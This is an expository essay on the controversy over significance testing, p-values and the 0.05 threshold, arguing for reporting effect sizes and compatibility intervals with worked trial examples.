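Psychology journals have carried essays for and against significance tests for decades. Van Dongen and van Grootel (2025), in *Overview on the Null Hypothesis Significance Test*, reviewed 42 of them from 2011 to 2018 and extracted 70 arguments against the method, 20 in its defence and 33 proposed remedies. They found that the writers seemed to talk past one another. One reason is that the arguments have different targets. Some apply to the p-value however researchers use it, and some only to the habit of dividing results at 0.05. Others concern selective reporting, which would do the same harm to any other statistic.

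### Criticisms of the p-value itself

The best-known misreading of a p-value of 0.05 is that the null hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true. The p-value cannot mean this, because its calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value and the probability that the null hypothesis is true can also be far apart, as in Benjamin and colleagues' calculation for psychology. If researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work, at the 0.05 level and with 80% power, they get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the 125 significant results are false. With 46% power, as in the invented trial, they get only 46 true positives and the same 45 false ones, so about half of the significant results are false.

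The 36% is an average over strong and weak results. Among results with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, there are about 3 false positives for every true one. Among those with p-values below 0.001, there is about 1 false positive for every 31 true ones. A reader told only that "p < 0.05" cannot tell a strong result from a weak one, which is one reason Greenland and colleagues want researchers to report the exact p-value.

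*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this arithmetic famous and added bias to it, defined as the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. If that share is one in ten, the 1,000 treatments yield 82 true positives and about 130 false ones, so 61% of the positive findings are false. Ioannidis concluded that for most study designs and settings, a research claim is more likely to be false than true.

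Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment under the same title, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suppose, but found the proof partly circular. In the example with a bias of one in ten, at least 90 of the 900 useless treatments get a positive report however good the data are. Even if the tests never erred, only 100 of the 190 positive findings (53%) would be true, so no study could give strong evidence for anything. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the examples in the original paper gave findings a 0.1% to 85% chance of being true. He thought the chance was probably below 50% for most research other than large randomised trials, even without bias. Whether most findings are false therefore depends on guesses about bias and about how many tested hypotheses are true. The 5% threshold does not measure the share of findings that are false, whatever those guesses are.

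Repeating the studies narrows that gap quickly, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. If researchers repeat all 125 significant studies at 80% power, 64 of the true findings and about 2 of the false ones are significant again, so only 3% of the findings that are significant both times are false. Many findings fail to replicate. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases, in which researchers had studied 166 links three or more times and consistently replicated only six.

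Mayo and Hand reply that nobody designed the p-value to be the probability of a hypothesis. Calculating that probability requires knowing how many of the 1,000 treatments work, and researchers rarely know this. They quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who compares critics to a police force that replaces its minimum height with a minimum weight and, because the old minimum was 6 foot, sets the new one at 6 stone. This is a fair defence of the p-value, but a doctor deciding whether to believe a finding needs the 36% figure, which can't be calculated from a p-value alone.

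A p-value also mixes the size of a difference with the precision of the estimate. In a trial with 200,000 patients per arm and death rates of 20.0% and 19.7%, the p-value is about 0.02, and the new treatment prevents one death for every 333 patients. In the invented trial, the new treatment appeared to prevent one death for every 20 patients, but the p-value was 0.06. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3 but have p-values of 0.13 and 0.003, because their standard errors are 2 and 1.

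Very large samples also turn small flaws into significant results. If 600 deaths went unrecorded in one arm of the large trial, that alone would create a difference of 0.3 points, and the p-value would again be about 0.02.

Defenders accept all this and treat the size of an effect as a separate question. Mayo and Hand would then ask how severely the data have tested claims about particular sizes. In the large trial, the claim that the treatment lowers the death rate by more than half a percentage point has a severity of only 0.06, so nobody could honestly cite the small p-value as evidence of a large benefit. This check works, but it requires the estimate and its standard error, from which readers can also calculate the 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.55 percentage points.

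Much of the trouble with large samples comes from the hypothesis that researchers usually test, which is that the difference is exactly zero. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Jacob Cohen both attacked this hypothesis because researchers often know it is false before they start. Meehl considered a worthless theory that predicts one group of people will score higher than another. In psychology most traits are at least faintly related, so the true difference is hardly ever zero, and by luck the theory predicts its direction correctly half the time. As samples grow, power approaches 100%, and the share of tests that give the theory significant support rises towards half. Better data therefore make it easier for a bad theory to survive, when they should make it harder. Van Dongen and van Grootel quote Meehl in 1990 calling the argument "revolutionary, not reformist", because it was aimed at the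 whole practice of supporting theories by refuting null hypotheses.

The criticism matters less in studies of ordinary size, because the null hypothesis only needs to be nearly true. If the new treatment in the invented trial saved one life per 1,000 patients, the trial would reject the null hypothesis in 5.02% of samples instead of 5%. The researchers would need about 2.5 million patients per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit that small.

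*Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) defends psychologists using the three-decision reading, which says they are really testing the direction of an effect. On this reading, researchers can learn something worthwhile from a two-sided test, but that doesn't answer Meehl's criticism, because a worthless theory predicts the right direction half the time.

A minimum-effect test, like the vaccine trial's test against 30% efficacy, does better. If the minimum is 1 percentage point, the trial with 200,000 patients per arm doesn't come close to rejecting the null hypothesis, and Meehl's worthless theory fails the test unless it happens to predict a sizeable difference. Riesthuis and Cribbie, in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, note that psychologists have had these tests for about 25 years, and that the tests' usefulness depends largely on how researchers justify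 the minimum.

The objection that no effect is exactly zero also undermines the calculation with 1,000 treatments, which assumed that 900 null hypotheses were exactly true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses the same problem in Ioannidis's model, which classifies hypotheses as true or false. If the objection is right, none of the 45 false alarms is strictly false. A critic can still say that 900 of the effects are negligible, but then the errors worth counting are claims that get an effect's direction wrong or greatly exaggerate its size, both of which selective reporting makes more common.

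### Criticisms of the threshold

In 2017 a British trial called ORBITA tested stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open, in about 200 patients with chest pain from heart disease. Half received a stent and half a sham operation. The patients with stents improved their treadmill time by 16.6 seconds more than the others, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to 42.0 and a p-value of 0.20. The investigators concluded that stents did not increase exercise time by more than the sham operation did, and the *New York Times* reported the finding as "unbelievable".

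Gelman, Carlin and Nallamothu (2019), in *ORBITA and coronary stents*, object that the investigators treated a non-significant difference as zero. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a benefit of 30 seconds, well inside the confidence interval. Testing the hypothesis that the true benefit is 30 seconds gives a p-value of 0.29, so the data fit the hoped-for effect slightly better than no effect. Gelman and colleagues don't claim that stents work. They calculate that even a gain of 21 seconds would move a typical patient only from the 50th to the 54th percentile of exercise time, and they think long-term effects on health matter much more.

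The same mistake can mislead a whole field. If five studies of the same hypothesis each give a p-value of 0.10, a reader who counts significant results sees five failures, but Fisher's method for combining p-values gives 0.01, as Greenland and colleagues point out. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found that several large replication projects had counted a replication as a success when both the original study and the repeat were non-significant. Small samples make this outcome likely even when a treatment works. If a treatment prevents a quarter of deaths, two trials with 100 patients per arm instead of 400 would both miss significance about 72% of the time, and so would appear to confirm that it has no effect.

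Some evidence suggests that useful treatments are overlooked this way. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* re-examined 113 non-significant outcomes from trials reported as negative. For 23 of them (20%), the probability that the treatment was better than the control was above 90%. With a heavily sceptical starting assumption, this was still true of 20 outcomes. If none of the treatments had any effect, and the calculation gave every effect size the same prior weight, about 8% of non-significant outcomes would have a probability above 90% by chance.

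Defenders of significance tests blame users for treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Neyman explained that he used "accept" only as shorthand and preferred "no evidence against H is found". He also criticised Fisher for moving too readily from a large p-value to the null hypothesis. The traditional safeguard is power. When a trial had a 90% chance of detecting an important effect but found nothing significant, researchers often conclude that the effect is absent. Greenland and colleagues show that this conclusion can be wrong. A trial has 90% power to detect a true effect of about 3.24 standard errors. If the estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero, in the direction of that effect, the p-value is 0.09 for no effect and 0.12 for the important effect. The data therefore fit the important effect better than no effect, even though the result is not significant and the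 power was high. An equivalence test avoids this error by comparing the estimate directly with the important effect.

The 0.05 threshold causes further trouble when people compare studies. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, imagine one study with an estimate of 25 and another with an estimate of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The p-values are 0.01 and 0.32, so only the first is significant, and it is tempting to ask why the effect appeared in one study and not in the other. But the difference between the estimates is 15, and its standard error is

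$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1,$$

which gives a z of 1.06 and a p-value of 0.29. Chance could easily explain the whole contrast. In a blog post of almost the same name, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, Gelman gives as a "horrible example" a 1988 paper on how electromagnetic fields of different frequencies affect brain tissue.

Moving the threshold would not help, because even p-values that are far apart can come from similar results. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which nearly everyone ignores, with one of 0.005, which most people consider strong evidence. The two results are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If they came from identical experiments, a test of the difference between them would give a z of about 1.1, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. Greenland and colleagues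 note that if two trials each have 80% power to detect a real effect, there is a 32% chance that one will be significant and the other will not.

Conversely, equal p-values can mislead readers into thinking that two estimates agree. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 and an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 4 both have a p-value of 0.003, but a test of the difference between them gives a p-value of 0.03. Their 95% intervals overlap, so a reader who checks only for overlap will also miss the evidence of a difference.

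Neyman and Pearson were not much attached to the exact threshold. They doubted that anyone would ever judge a single sample differently on learning that its p-value was really 0.03 or 0.06 rather than 0.05. Critics point out that a significant result in one study and a non-significant result in another do not show that the studies differ. This is no reason to abandon tests, because researchers can estimate the difference between the studies and test that. Dropping the labels "significant" and "non-significant" only partly solves the problem, because p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 look very different even without them.

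### Selective reporting and exaggerated effects

If the true benefit in the invented trial were 2 percentage points, an estimate in the right direction would be significant only if it exceeded about 5.3 points. It would then be at least 2.6 times the true benefit. The researchers would have done nothing wrong, and their estimates would be correct on average over many repetitions of the trial. The exaggeration appears when someone looks only at the significant results.

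Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose calculating this risk for individual studies. The user supplies the study's standard error, s, and a plausible true effect, D, taken from other research and never from the study itself. Then one imagines repeating the study many times and keeps only the significant results. The share of these that point in the wrong direction is the rate of sign errors, or "Type S" errors. For a positive D and a normally distributed estimate, it is

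$$\frac{\Phi(-1.96 - D/s)}{1 - \Phi(1.96 - D/s) + \Phi(-1.96 - D/s)},$$

where Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. The denominator is the power. The exaggeration ratio, or "Type M" error (M for magnitude), is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by D. With the invented trial's standard error of 2.68 points, the results are as follows.

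| True difference (points) | Power | Significant results in the wrong direction | Average significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 15% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 11.6% | 3% | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 46% | under 0.1% | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 7.5 | 80% | under 0.1% | 8.4 | 1.1 |

We would therefore expect a significant estimate to be about 6.5 points whether the true benefit is 1 point or 5. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors when it is below about 10%. They also reject the common idea that a significant result from a small study is especially impressive because the researchers succeeded against the odds.

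Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 Americans in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Other research has found that the percentage of girls born differs by between less than 0.3 points and about 2 points with factors such as race, birth order and the parents' age, and by up to 3 points under poverty and famine. Gelman and Carlin expect any effect of beauty to be well under 1 point. If beauty made a difference of 0.3 points, 40% of significant results from a study of this size would point the wrong way, and significant results would exaggerate the effect 25-fold on average. Researchers would need at least a million parents to study a difference of 0.1 points. A power calculation that assumed the study's own estimate of 8 points would wrongly make the sample look adequate.

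In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025), Lakens disputes the value of both measures. He argues that the idea of a sign error is incoherent, and that the calculation only reproduces the false-alarm rate of a directional test or the share of positive findings that are false. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count sign errors as a share of all trials or only of the significant ones. With a true difference of 1 point, only about 1% of all trials are significant in the wrong direction, but these make up 15% of the significant ones. The 1% is enough for someone who sees every trial, but someone who reads a journal that prints only significant results needs the 15%.

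Lakens has a better case on exaggeration. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which he wrote with several colleagues, recommends reporting the critical effect size instead of the exaggeration ratio. This is the smallest estimate that could have been significant, or 5.3 points in the invented trial. Readers can see from it that any significant estimate had to be large, and calculating it doesn't require a guess at the true effect. Gelman and Carlin's method does require that guess, so a sceptic can make any study look hopeless by picking a small enough effect. They guard against this by requiring outside evidence, which is plentiful for the sex ratio at birth but may not exist for a new discovery. The exaggeration ratio is also an average over many imagined studies, so dividing one published estimate by it does not give a corrected estimate.

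In a reply that Lakens published with his post, Gelman still recommended both measures to people who select results by significance. He rarely uses them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results that way.

Researchers can also select results within a single study by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. Doing this until the p-value falls below 0.05 is known as p-hacking. One way is to test the data repeatedly as they come in and stop once the p-value is below 0.05. A team that tests its data halfway through and again at the end, and claims success if either p-value is below 0.05, has a false-alarm rate of about 8% instead of 5%. With five evenly spaced tests, the rate is about 14%.

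Researchers can raise their false-alarm rate without running many tests or intending to mislead anyone. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a team looks at the results for men and women, then tests whichever sex shows the larger difference. It runs only one test, but its false-alarm rate is 9.75% instead of 5%, because it would have tested the other sex if the data had come out differently. Gelman calls this the garden of forking paths in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*. He therefore thinks the American Statistical Association asked for too little when it told researchers to disclose which analyses they had conducted. A valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have conducted with other data, including how they would have coded the answers and whom they would have excluded.

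The stent trial shows how far one defensible choice can move a p-value. Its investigators compared how much each group's exercise time had improved. By chance, the stent group had a higher average starting time, 528 seconds compared with 490. Subtracting each patient's full starting time over-corrects for this difference, because unusually high or low times tend to be followed by more typical ones. Gelman and colleagues used a regression that subtracts only part of the starting time, and got a benefit of 21 seconds and a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.20. The investigators had registered their plan in advance, so nobody suspects them of choosing their analysis for its result. But a team that wanted a success could have chosen the regression and published in a journal that accepts p-values up to 0.10.

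Language models have made such choices easier to try. Many researchers now use them to label texts, for example by topic or tone, and then test hypotheses on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) varied the model and its instructions. Even with only the best-performing models tested, at least 94% of hypotheses had some set-up that led to the wrong conclusion, and at least 96% had one that led to the right conclusion. The paper recommends registering every set-up in advance and reporting the results from all of them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that existing safeguards do not transfer easily to this kind of research. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not yet been released, so that nobody can try the model beforehand.

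Selective publication and the search for a favourable result can distort findings even without p-values. A journal that banned p-values and published only trials with an estimated benefit above 5 points would report an average benefit of 6.3 points for a treatment whose true benefit is 2. Researchers can also search for an interval that excludes zero. Gelman writes that confidence intervals, Bayes factors (which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data) and any other method "can and will be twisted", even by accident. Mayo and Hand, who disagree with him about whether to test null hypotheses, make the same point. They add that some Bayesian trials with early looks at the data have had inflated false-alarm rates, which the trials' posterior probabilities did not reflect.

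Mayo and Hand disagree with Gelman about the remedy. They want the p-value to account for every choice that depended on the data, and they want a threshold that critics can hold researchers to. Gelman would rather fit a single model that includes all the comparisons the researchers might have made, and report its estimate for each.

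## The case for reporting effect sizes and intervals

Long before Gelman proposed reporting an estimate for every comparison, medical statisticians were asking researchers to report estimates instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant. Gardner and Altman (1986), in *Confidence intervals rather than P values*, told British doctors that investigators usually want to know how large a difference is, and that this sorting had distracted them from it. They wanted papers to give confidence intervals for the main findings in both the text and the abstract.

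In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014), the American epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman asks researchers to measure an effect's size and its precision separately, instead of blending them in a p-value. As editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, he told authors that they would improve their chances of publication by leaving out significance tests. Greenland and Poole (2013) quote the journal's instructions as "strongly" discouraging p-values and talk of significance. In psychology, Geoff Cumming promoted a similar programme called "the new statistics". It consists of effect sizes, intervals and meta-analysis (pooling estimates from several studies), so that each study adds to a running estimate instead of having to settle the question alone.

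In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane published a comment in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories, asking scientists to retire statistical significance. According to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019), researchers should stop treating p-values and confidence intervals as categorical but could still report exact p-values. When Ioannidis objected, Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019) defended the proposal in a reply, *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical*.

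Journals have adopted confidence intervals more readily than they have stopped classing results as significant or not. *Statistics with Confidence* (Altman, Machin and colleagues, 2000) reports that 4% of the *British Medical Journal*'s statistical papers used confidence intervals in 1977 and 62% did in 1994, after the journal began to require them. In the *American Journal of Physiology*, one paper out of 370 gave them in 1996. The biostatistician John Carlin cites a review of medical abstracts in which the share with intervals rose from 0.5% in 1975 to 29% in 2021, while 77% of the abstracts from 2015 to 2021 still used the language of significance. He sees no clear progress in the leading medical journals (*Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science*, 2026).

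### Differences, ratios and numbers needed to treat

Anyone who reports an effect size has to choose one. The invented trial offers three, all from the same 140 deaths.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 5 points | −0.3 to 10.3 points |
| Risk ratio (new ÷ old) | 0.75 | 0.55 to 1.02 |
| Number needed to treat | 20 | from 10 up to infinity, and beyond it to one extra death per 390 treated |

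The risk difference is the most useful of these for a decision, because it gives the number of deaths prevented per 100 patients treated. The risk ratio leaves out how dangerous the illness was to begin with. Suppose the ratio of 0.75 holds for every kind of patient. The new treatment then lowers a 40% risk of dying by 10 percentage points, and a 2% risk by half a point. Both risks fall by a quarter, but the patient with the 2% risk may reasonably decline a treatment with nasty side effects. The ratio is still useful because it often varies less from one group of patients to another than the difference does. A doctor can multiply the trial's ratio by a patient's own risk to estimate that patient's risk with the new treatment.

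The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the risk difference, so a difference of 0.05 means treating 20 patients for a year to prevent one death. This is easy to picture, but it causes problems when the interval for the difference includes zero. As the difference shrinks from 5 points to 1 point to 0.1 points, the number grows from 20 to 100 to 1,000, and at zero it is infinite. Below zero the treatment does harm, and the number becomes the count of patients treated per extra death. The lower limit of the invented trial's interval is about −0.25 points before rounding, or one extra death per 390 patients. Simply inverting both limits gives "−390 to 10", which leaves out the estimate of 20. With 900 patients per arm and the same death rates, the interval for the difference is 1.5 to 8.5 points, and inverting it gives a sensible 12 to 67. It is safer to reason with differences and convert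 at the end, if at all.

When the outcome is a score or a duration rather than a death, researchers, psychologists especially, often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Carlin describes a trial of the drug simvastatin in patients on ventilators. The treated patients averaged 12.6 days off the ventilator and the others 11.5, with standard deviations of about 10 days, so the difference of 1.1 days becomes a standardised effect of 0.11. A doctor can weigh 1.1 days against the cost of a drug, but would have to turn 0.11 back into days first. If the investigators had enrolled more similar patients, with a standard deviation of 5 days, the same 1.1 days would have become 0.22.

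The usual labels for standardised effects can mislead. Jacob Cohen's convention calls an effect of 0.2 standard deviations "small" and one of 0.5 "medium". The simvastatin investigators designed their trial to detect a gain of 2.6 days, or about 0.26 standard deviations. That counts as "small", but they evidently thought it important enough to recruit more than 500 very sick people. Standardised effects are useful for pooling studies that used different questionnaires to measure the same thing. For most other purposes, it is better to follow Gardner and Altman's advice and present findings on the original scale of measurement.

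### Reading an interval against the smallest important difference

Readers can't decide what to do from an estimate of 5 points and an interval from −0.3 to 10.3 alone. They also need to know the smallest difference that would change the decision, which has to come from outside the data. Suppose doctors would switch to the new treatment for a benefit of 3 points or more. The table compares that threshold with the intervals from five trials, most of which appeared above.

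| Patients per arm | Death rates, old and new | 95% interval (points) | Significant at 0.05? | Compared with 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20% and 15% | 3.3 to 6.7 | Yes | Clearly important |
| 900 | 20% and 15% | 1.5 to 8.5 | Yes | Undecided |
| 400 | 20% and 15% | −0.3 to 10.3 | No | Undecided |
| 4,000 | 17.5% and 17.0% | −1.2 to 2.2 | No | Clearly unimportant |
| 200,000 | 20.0% and 19.7% | 0.05 to 0.55 | Yes | Clearly unimportant |

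The last two columns are largely unrelated. The trial with 900 patients per arm has the sample size that a conventional power calculation would give for a 5-point difference. If it finds exactly 5 points, the result is comfortably significant, but the doctors still don't know whether the benefit reaches 3 points. They would need about 2,800 patients per arm for an estimate of 5 points to put the whole interval above 3. The fourth row follows the logic of an equivalence test, with a slightly wider interval.

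The 3-point limit is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. For a single cheap injection, one life saved per 100 patients might be plenty. For a year of gruelling treatment, some patients would want 8 points. The first trial's interval, 3.3 to 6.7 points, shows that the treatment clearly meets a 1-point limit and clearly falls short of an 8-point one. Someone who wanted 5 points would have to wait for more data. Readers can apply any of these limits to one published interval, but they can't do so with a published test against zero or 3 points. Likewise, an auditor and a regulator who disagree about how large a gap in selection rates matters can use the same interval.

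The simvastatin trial shows how leaving out this comparison can make an undecided result look negative. Its p-value was 0.21, and the investigators concluded that the drug "did not improve clinical outcomes". The interval for the gain ran from −0.6 to 2.8 days off the ventilator, which includes both zero and the 2.6 days that the trial was designed to detect. A gain of 2.6 days fits the data less well than no gain does (p = 0.08 against 0.21), but every gain between zero and 2.2 days fits better than none. The result is even less settled if the 2.6 days used in the power calculation was larger than the smallest gain that would matter, as often happens.

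*Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials* examined 127 comparisons published in six leading journals from 2010 to 2014. Of these, 92 were not significant, and 56 of the 92 were still compatible with a worthwhile benefit. That count depends on a generous definition, which included any trial whose interval reached down to a risk ratio of 0.75. The interval from a small trial of a useless drug will usually reach that far. The figure therefore shows how many trials were undecided, but it is weak evidence of how many good treatments doctors missed. Psychologists may be worse at reporting non-significant results. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* estimates that, in ten journals and three sample years, 81% of articles discussing a non-significant effect may have treated it as no effect.

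### Compatibility intervals, p-value curves and bits

Greenland (2026) argues in *Meta-statistics* that the word "confidence" is also unwarranted, because the 95% depends on assumptions that nobody can be sure of in most medical research. He would call the range from −0.3 to 10.3 a compatibility interval, meaning the true differences that fit the data reasonably well (p above 0.05) given the rest of the model. The numbers stay the same, but "compatibility" is a weaker claim, because false ideas can also be compatible with data. People once blamed malaria on bad air near swamps. This theory fitted what they saw and led them to drain swamps and build houses higher up, which helped, but it would have misled them about bed nets.

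Mansournia, Nazemipour and Etminan (2022), in *P-value, compatibility, and S-value*, call "significance" and "confidence" overconfidence terms. Changing terminology is slow, however, and *From Inference to Ritual* suggests the more modest step of teaching the new terms alongside the old ones, which students will still encounter in journals.

Some true differences inside an interval are more compatible with the data than others, but the interval alone doesn't show this. Plotting the p-value for every possible true difference produces a curve that does. For the invented trial, the curve peaks at the estimate of 5 points and falls evenly on both sides. A horizontal line at 0.05 meets the curve at the ends of the 95% interval, and a line at 0.50 marks a much narrower range, from 3.2 to 6.8 points. Compatibility changes gradually at the ends of the 95% interval. A true difference of 10.2 points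 has a p-value of 0.052 and lies inside the interval, while one of 10.3 has a p-value of 0.048 and lies just outside. Rothman therefore advises readers to pay little attention to exactly where an interval stops.

The curve also shows what a lone p-value leaves out. A second invented trial might have 45,000 patients per arm and death rates of 20.0% and 19.5%. Its p-value for no difference is 0.06, the same as in the first trial, but its curve is narrow and peaks at half a percentage point. Its 95% interval ends at about 1.0 points, compared with 10.3 in the first trial. A doctor who would switch treatments for a 3-point reduction in the death rate can rule out the treatment in the second trial but not the one in the first.

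The p-value's own scale is hard to read. The step from 0.05 to 0.01 is a real change in how surprising the data are, while the equally long step from 0.99 to 0.95 is next to nothing. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, convert the p-value into bits of information, using a formula from information theory:

$$s = -\log_2(p).$$

The result, called an S-value (S for surprisal), is the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be as surprising as the data. Four heads in a row have a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625, so the invented trial's p-value of 0.06 gives about 4 bits of information against the hypothesis of no difference. Few people would conclude from four heads that a coin was rigged. The usual threshold of 0.05 gives slightly more, 4.3 bits, and the 0.005 that Benjamin and colleagues want for new discoveries gives 7.6. *Multiple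 Confidence Intervals and Surprisal Intervals to Avoid Significance Fallacy* calculates that going from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 2.3 bits, while going from 0.99 to 0.95 adds 0.06.

An S-value can exceed 1, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for the probability that a hypothesis is true. Otherwise it gives the same information as the p-value. Researchers who want a verdict could adopt 4.3 bits as a threshold, which is equivalent to p = 0.05. A paper that reported only the 4 bits against no difference would be as uninformative as one that reported only p = 0.06. The trial also provides 4 bits against a benefit of 10 points and about 2 bits against a benefit of 2 points.

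### Antidepressants and autism

In 2017 Brown and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on children whose mothers had taken antidepressants during pregnancy, a study that Greenland uses as a central example. After a first round of statistical adjustment for differences between the mothers, the hazard ratio for autism was 1.59 (95% interval 1.17 to 2.17), meaning that the rate of diagnosis was 59% higher among exposed children than among unexposed children. A second method, which weighted the families by a large set of recorded characteristics, gave a hazard ratio of 1.61, with an interval from 0.997 to 2.59 and a p-value of 0.0505. The researchers concluded that exposure "was not associated with autism spectrum disorder".

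Greenland recommends giving the p-value for several effect sizes in cases like this. Worked out from the published interval, they are as follows.

| Supposed hazard ratio | p-value | Bits against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no association) | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| 1.25 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 6.6 |

Of these five values, only a tripling fits the data worse than no association, and a doubling fits far better. The second method hardly changed the estimate but reduced its precision by about as much as discarding more than half the data would have. The researchers' own earlier meta-analysis had found a ratio of 1.7 (1.1 to 2.6), and Greenland points to a 2016 review of 16 cohort studies that found 1.74. The new study therefore agreed closely with the older ones, but the press presented it as evidence against them.

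None of this shows that the drugs cause autism, and Greenland does not argue that they do. Mothers who take antidepressants differ from those who don't, most obviously in having depression, and these differences may explain some or all of the higher rate. That conclusion would have been defensible, but "not associated" was a wrong description of the data.

Greenland also suspects a motive. Most writing about p-hacking assumes that researchers want small p-values, but people with a stake in a drug's safety may want large ones, and they can get them by adding adjustments until the interval includes 1. The published figures show that researchers can game a threshold in either direction, but not whether anyone did so here, since the second method may well have been the better one.

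### Anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation

The *Nature* comment gave another example, in which two studies with the same estimate seemed to contradict each other. A Danish study had linked COX-2 inhibitors, a type of anti-inflammatory painkiller, to atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. A later study from Taiwan, *The association between the use of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation* (2013), compared 7,280 patients who had the disorder with ten times as many who did not. It reported no significant association with COX-2 inhibitors except in patients with chronic kidney or lung disease, and presented this as a "unique finding".

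Amrhein, Greenland and McShane report that both studies found a risk ratio of 1.2, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.33 (p = 0.0003) in the earlier study and from 0.97 to 1.48 (p = 0.09) in the later one. The results differed only in precision. Pooling them in the standard way, which gives more weight to the more precise study, again yields 1.2, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.31, so the later study slightly strengthens the evidence for a raised risk that it supposedly contradicted.

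The mistake mattered because there was so little other evidence. Schmidt and Rothman (2014), in *Mistaken inference caused by reliance on and misinterpretation of a significance test*, note that only two studies had examined the question and that both the drugs and the disorder are very common. Greenland gives a similar example about statins and brain tumours, in which an odds ratio of 0.75 (0.48 to 1.17) was reported as not supporting earlier findings of 0.72 and 0.76.

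### What an interval shares with a test

Sceptics answer that a confidence interval is only a set of significance tests in another form, and mathematically they are right. *P-values and confidence intervals* (1998) calls the two methods "essentially reciprocal", and its subtitle describes them as two sides of the same unsatisfactory coin. But an interval gives more information than a p-value. A reader can approximately recover the invented trial's p-value from its interval, but not the interval from the p-value alone, because a p-value of 0.06 could come from an interval ending at 10.3 points or at 1.0.

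The objection does apply to the custom of always using 95%. Greenland and colleagues concede that a 95% interval forces the 0.05 cutoff on readers by lumping together all the effect sizes inside it, and that in this respect it is as bad as calling results significant or not. The curve of p-values avoids this problem, as does a short table like the one for the antidepressants, but few journals print either.

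A more practical complaint is that people look at an interval only to see whether it includes zero, or 1 for a ratio. Carlin describes a paper submitted in 2020 with a risk ratio of 1.05 and an interval from 1.00 to 1.10. An editor at *JAMA* asked for a third decimal place, the interval became 0.999 to 1.098, and the published paper stated that the result was not statistically significant. *How confidence intervals become confusion intervals* mentions two meta-analyses of aspirin that found the same ratio, 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00), but drew different conclusions.

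Altman accepted that the habit of checking whether an interval includes zero was common. He replied that printing the interval, rather than only a p-value, at least lets readers interpret the result differently. This is a good reason to print intervals, but only experiments can show whether readers take the opportunity. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane probably had the better remedy when they asked people to stop checking for zero altogether, though it depends on editors who have shown little sign of wanting to stop.

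The most serious limitation is that an interval accounts only for chance variation, and only for results that nobody selected. Suppose journals published only significant results. If the true benefit in the invented trial were 2 points, about 75% of the published "95%" intervals would contain it. If the true benefit were 1 point, 47% would. Running many comparisons causes the same problem for intervals as for tests.

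Rothman opposes routinely widening intervals to allow for the number of comparisons. The adjustment reduces false alarms but causes more misses. He thinks it makes sense when the data are close to random numbers, as in a study of psychic powers, but not in a study of what a drug does to the body, where real effects are likely. His position is reasonable when researchers report every comparison. But a reader who sees only the most striking one has no protection against false alarms, and in that case the defenders of thresholds have the stronger argument.

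Bias is harder to deal with than selection because more data do not reduce it. Greenland and Poole quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wrote in 1982 that "precision can increase without limit but accuracy cannot". A very large study with a hidden flaw produces a very narrow interval around the wrong value. P-values have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to return to them, but an interval may look more trustworthy than it should.

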